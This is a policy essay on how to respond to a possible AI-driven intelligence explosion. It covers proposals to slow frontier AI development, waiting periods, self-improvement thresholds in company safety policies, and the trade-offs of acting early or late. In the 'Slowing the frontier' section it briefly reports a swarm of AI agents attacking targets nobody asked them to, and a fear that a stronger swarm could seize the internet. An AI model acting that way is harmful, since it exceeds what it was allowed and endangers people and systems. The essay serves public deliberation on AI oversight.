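William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do has been growing roughly 25-fold a year because of more chips and better algorithms, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow at nearly AI's rate, even without a software explosion.

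The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb in 1945. At ten times the speed, people would have about 28 months to negotiate an equivalent treaty, barely longer than the rule in the example took.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all the other problems to a well-behaved superintelligence, as is commonly suggested, because some would arrive before it did and some opportunities would close early. A small group in control of the leading AI systems might use them to seize a country, and nobody could then take the power back. Whoever first reached valuable resources in space might keep them permanently. People would also have to decide whether AI systems can have rights, preferably before whole industries depend on the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want safeguards against seizures of power, and early work on laws for space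 and for digital minds.

This programme assumes that more research quickly leads to more technology. If the need for experiments, factories and consent slows that process, most of these questions can wait. Safeguards against a seizure of power would still be worth having, because governments can misuse even ordinary AI for surveillance.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the defence comes first. Suppose a new way to engineer viruses will arrive in 10 years and a defence in 15, and each unprotected year carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The five-year gap carries a risk of about 1%. Doubling the pace of all technology would halve the gap and the risk. Developing the defence three years sooner and delaying the virus technology by two years would eliminate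 both.

The principle applies even without a singularity, but it depends on people knowing which technologies are dangerous and having some influence over their timing. A feedback loop could make this harder by changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, AI would probably speed up designing a virus more than running the clinical trials of a vaccine.

### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

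Amodei thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace, and the United States would try to coordinate with China. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of a 2026 letter by employees of AI companies, which the essay links to.

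On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned the plan into an outline for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks whenever they began to train such a model or use it internally, and a regulator could block a model that posed an unacceptable danger. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could require more.

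The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a much more capable new model could not help build its successors, except through safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a reactor's control rod, which reduces how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. A waiting period is more like the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor, because it makes each round of AI development take longer without reducing the gains from that round.

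The invented loop shows why this could matter. Suppose that each doubling requires a new model and that a wait of 75 days, about 2.5 months, follows each one. The time in months for $n$ doublings becomes

$$20\,(1-0.8^n) + 2.5n$$

which no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. After 24 months capability has risen about 23-fold, so the rule at least arrives in a world that the officials can still describe. With a wait of only 14 days, the rise is more than 3,000-fold.

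That calculation overstates the delay because it assumes research stops during every wait, when people and older models would carry on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a fuller model by the AI Futures Project. If the 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

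A waiting period slows progress mostly when there is a feedback loop, which is the case it is meant for. Its supporters could emphasize this advantage more. If a new model makes research only 5% faster than the previous one did, holding it back for 75 days loses about four days of progress. If it makes research 50% faster, the same wait loses more than five weeks. A pause on training loses about the same amount of progress whether or not the loop exists.

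### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also moved the pretraining run for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, and has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

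Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that it pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the training run will presumably start with better methods than it would have in November. The 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid acceleration, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

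Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from the 14 days. Evaluators inside the company could check both the dates and the exemptions, which is a good reason to introduce them before relying on any limit on pace.

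### Objections to a slowdown

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's first call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The usual argument against slowing is that China would get ahead, which is partly why Amodei rejects a complete stop. But he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the year or two he wants is longer than that. His plan therefore depends on either reaching an agreement with China or slowing China down too, for example by restricting its access to chips.

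Others doubt the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects expensive rules to protect rich laboratories from competitors that can't afford to comply. The first objection is stronger, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for several regulators. The second has less force against a law that exempts smaller companies, though a company that grew and became a frontier developer would still face the full cost.

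Many critics think the plan does too little. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that careful operation and moderate caution would make the risks small. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Casar responded to the essay by saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

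Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of study would solve most of it, a small domestic slowdown could help a great deal. If it would take a decade, the same slowdown would change little, and only an international agreement could provide enough time.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching gains in safety, though he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Regulators can measure computing power much more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But if the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, so does the amount of effective research a fixed cap allows.

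### Meta's proposal

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, says Mark Zuckerberg has called on all AI companies, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

This assumes that a shortage of computing power would slow the loop, which is plausible even if AI labour can replace experiments, because automated researchers also run on chips. But a limit on research's *share* of computing power weakens as the total grows. If a company cut research from 60% to 20% of its computing power, and its total grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, research would have as much computing power as before in about 11 months. The limit would also be hard to define, since a more efficient algorithm reduces the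 computing power needed both to serve customers and to do research.

Wang expects models to automate AI research because he thinks it is much less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude's help, which others were still checking. In Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang says the remaining obstacles are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of that list, but they expect such obstacles to last for decades.

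Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. According to Common Dreams, Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately. A voluntary limit on research spending would put any company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignored it, so Meta's proposal probably needs enforcement as much as Amodei's does.

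### Thresholds on the rate of progress

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a single model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A feedback loop could run through many models, none of which looks decisive by itself, so these policies should arguably also set a threshold for the speed of progress.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways for the company to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the fastest pace the company has sustained without significant help from AI. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

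OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a higher threshold. Its most severe level for self-improvement includes generational improvements made five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

Early in November, Anthropic's prospectus for investors said that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold, and an amendment on 10 November said that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. On 9 November, its technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model probably did not meet the threshold. No other company seems to have made such a declaration by early December 2026.

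METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's public findings on Anthropic's doubled pace as evidence that the company had crossed it before the announcement. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

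Such disagreements are hard to avoid because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. If a company needs six months of scores to establish that its pace has doubled, in that time it makes progress that would have taken a year at the old pace. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

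Letting the company act on expectations solves part of that problem, but outsiders then need to see the forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept out of its public report. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed tracking perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Companies could publish perplexity more easily, but it would miss much of what happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that helped to produce reasoning models.

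Under Anthropic's current policy, development can continue after the threshold is reached, but the company plans to record all critical work on AI, do more ambitious security research and test alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

Requiring that AI caused the doubling helps predict what comes next, because an acceleration due to hiring may end when the money runs out, while one due to AI may grow. The cause hardly matters for a government's lead time, because a rule that takes 24 months will be just as late whether AI or chips doubled the pace.

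### The cost of acting too early or too late

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, and car makers and refineries adapted to it. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and didn't finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

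Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies they could easily correct, and to look for mistakes early, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. That advice suits the no-singularity view very well, but a feedback loop leaves less time to follow it. Suppose the harm becomes clear after an 8-fold rise in capability and control becomes impractical after a 32-fold rise. If capability doubles every 7 months, people have 14 months to act between those points. If it doubles every 4 months, they have 8, and on the shrinking curve they have less than 4. A rule that takes 6 months to make would fit the first two windows, but one that takes 24 months would miss all three.

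Unnecessary caution can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, then getting it three months later would mean about five million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, that is as bad as a 0.06 percentage point increase in the chance that everyone dies.

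Ord estimates a one in 10 existential risk from AI. If we treat this as a one in 10 chance that everyone dies, a three-month delay would have to remove only 0.6% of the risk to break even. If the risk were one in 1,000, the delay would have to remove 60% of it. People who disagree about the delay may therefore value lives in the same way and differ only about how large the risk is, or about whether researchers would use the time well.

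A delay is also easier to reverse than a catastrophe, which is a reason to lean towards caution when the estimates are close. But some side effects of a delay may last. A regulator could keep emergency powers long after the emergency, and a country that fell behind might never catch up.

### Where the measures agree and conflict

The entries below are rough judgements about how much each measure would help if the view at the head of the column were true.

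| Measure | Curve continues | Feedback loop | Prediction fails | No singularity | Growing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, disease monitoring and software repair | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful | Very useful |
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection and expert officials | Useful | Useful | Useful | Very useful | Useful |
| Restrictions drafted in advance, with a trigger | Useful | Very useful | Useful | Slightly useful | Useful |
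| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Slightly useful | Very useful | Useful | Slightly useful | Useful |
| Waiting period or cap on AI research | Little effect | Very useful | Buys time | Little effect | Useful if AI is a main danger |
| Pause on frontier training | Mostly a cost | Useful if rivals join | Buys time | Mostly a cost | Depends on the risk |
| Open models | Useful | Risky | Risky | Very useful | Depends on the threat |

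The first two rows are the safest choices because they deal with harms that people can already cause and do not depend on a date. Drafting restrictions in advance is also a sound choice if the law lets officials revise or drop them. A waiting period and a cap on research address a danger that exists only if research feeds back on itself. Both are still reasonable precautions for someone who doubts that this will happen, because their drawbacks are fairly small, though a cap would have greater drawbacks than a waiting period if it also held back ordinary research by people.

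The sharpest conflict is over access to AI models. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If its developer keeps it private, fewer attackers can use it, but hospitals and small firms cannot use it to repair their systems. If another group then builds or steals a similar model, these defenders will be late in starting repairs. Publishing the model lets them start at once but also gives every attacker the same tool.

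Under the no-singularity view, wide access to models is usually better, because many defenders find and fix many flaws and no single failure is final. Under the feedback-loop view, releasing a model widely could let anyone use it to build a stronger one without being subject to any waiting period. A hundred groups at the frontier would be harder to slow down than five, but one group could more easily dominate if there were only five.

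Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible helps a little here. A company that keeps a model private can publish it next month, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. That favours giving defenders access first and the public later. Public access has to follow soon enough that people outside the first group aren't left exposed to attackers who already have something as good.
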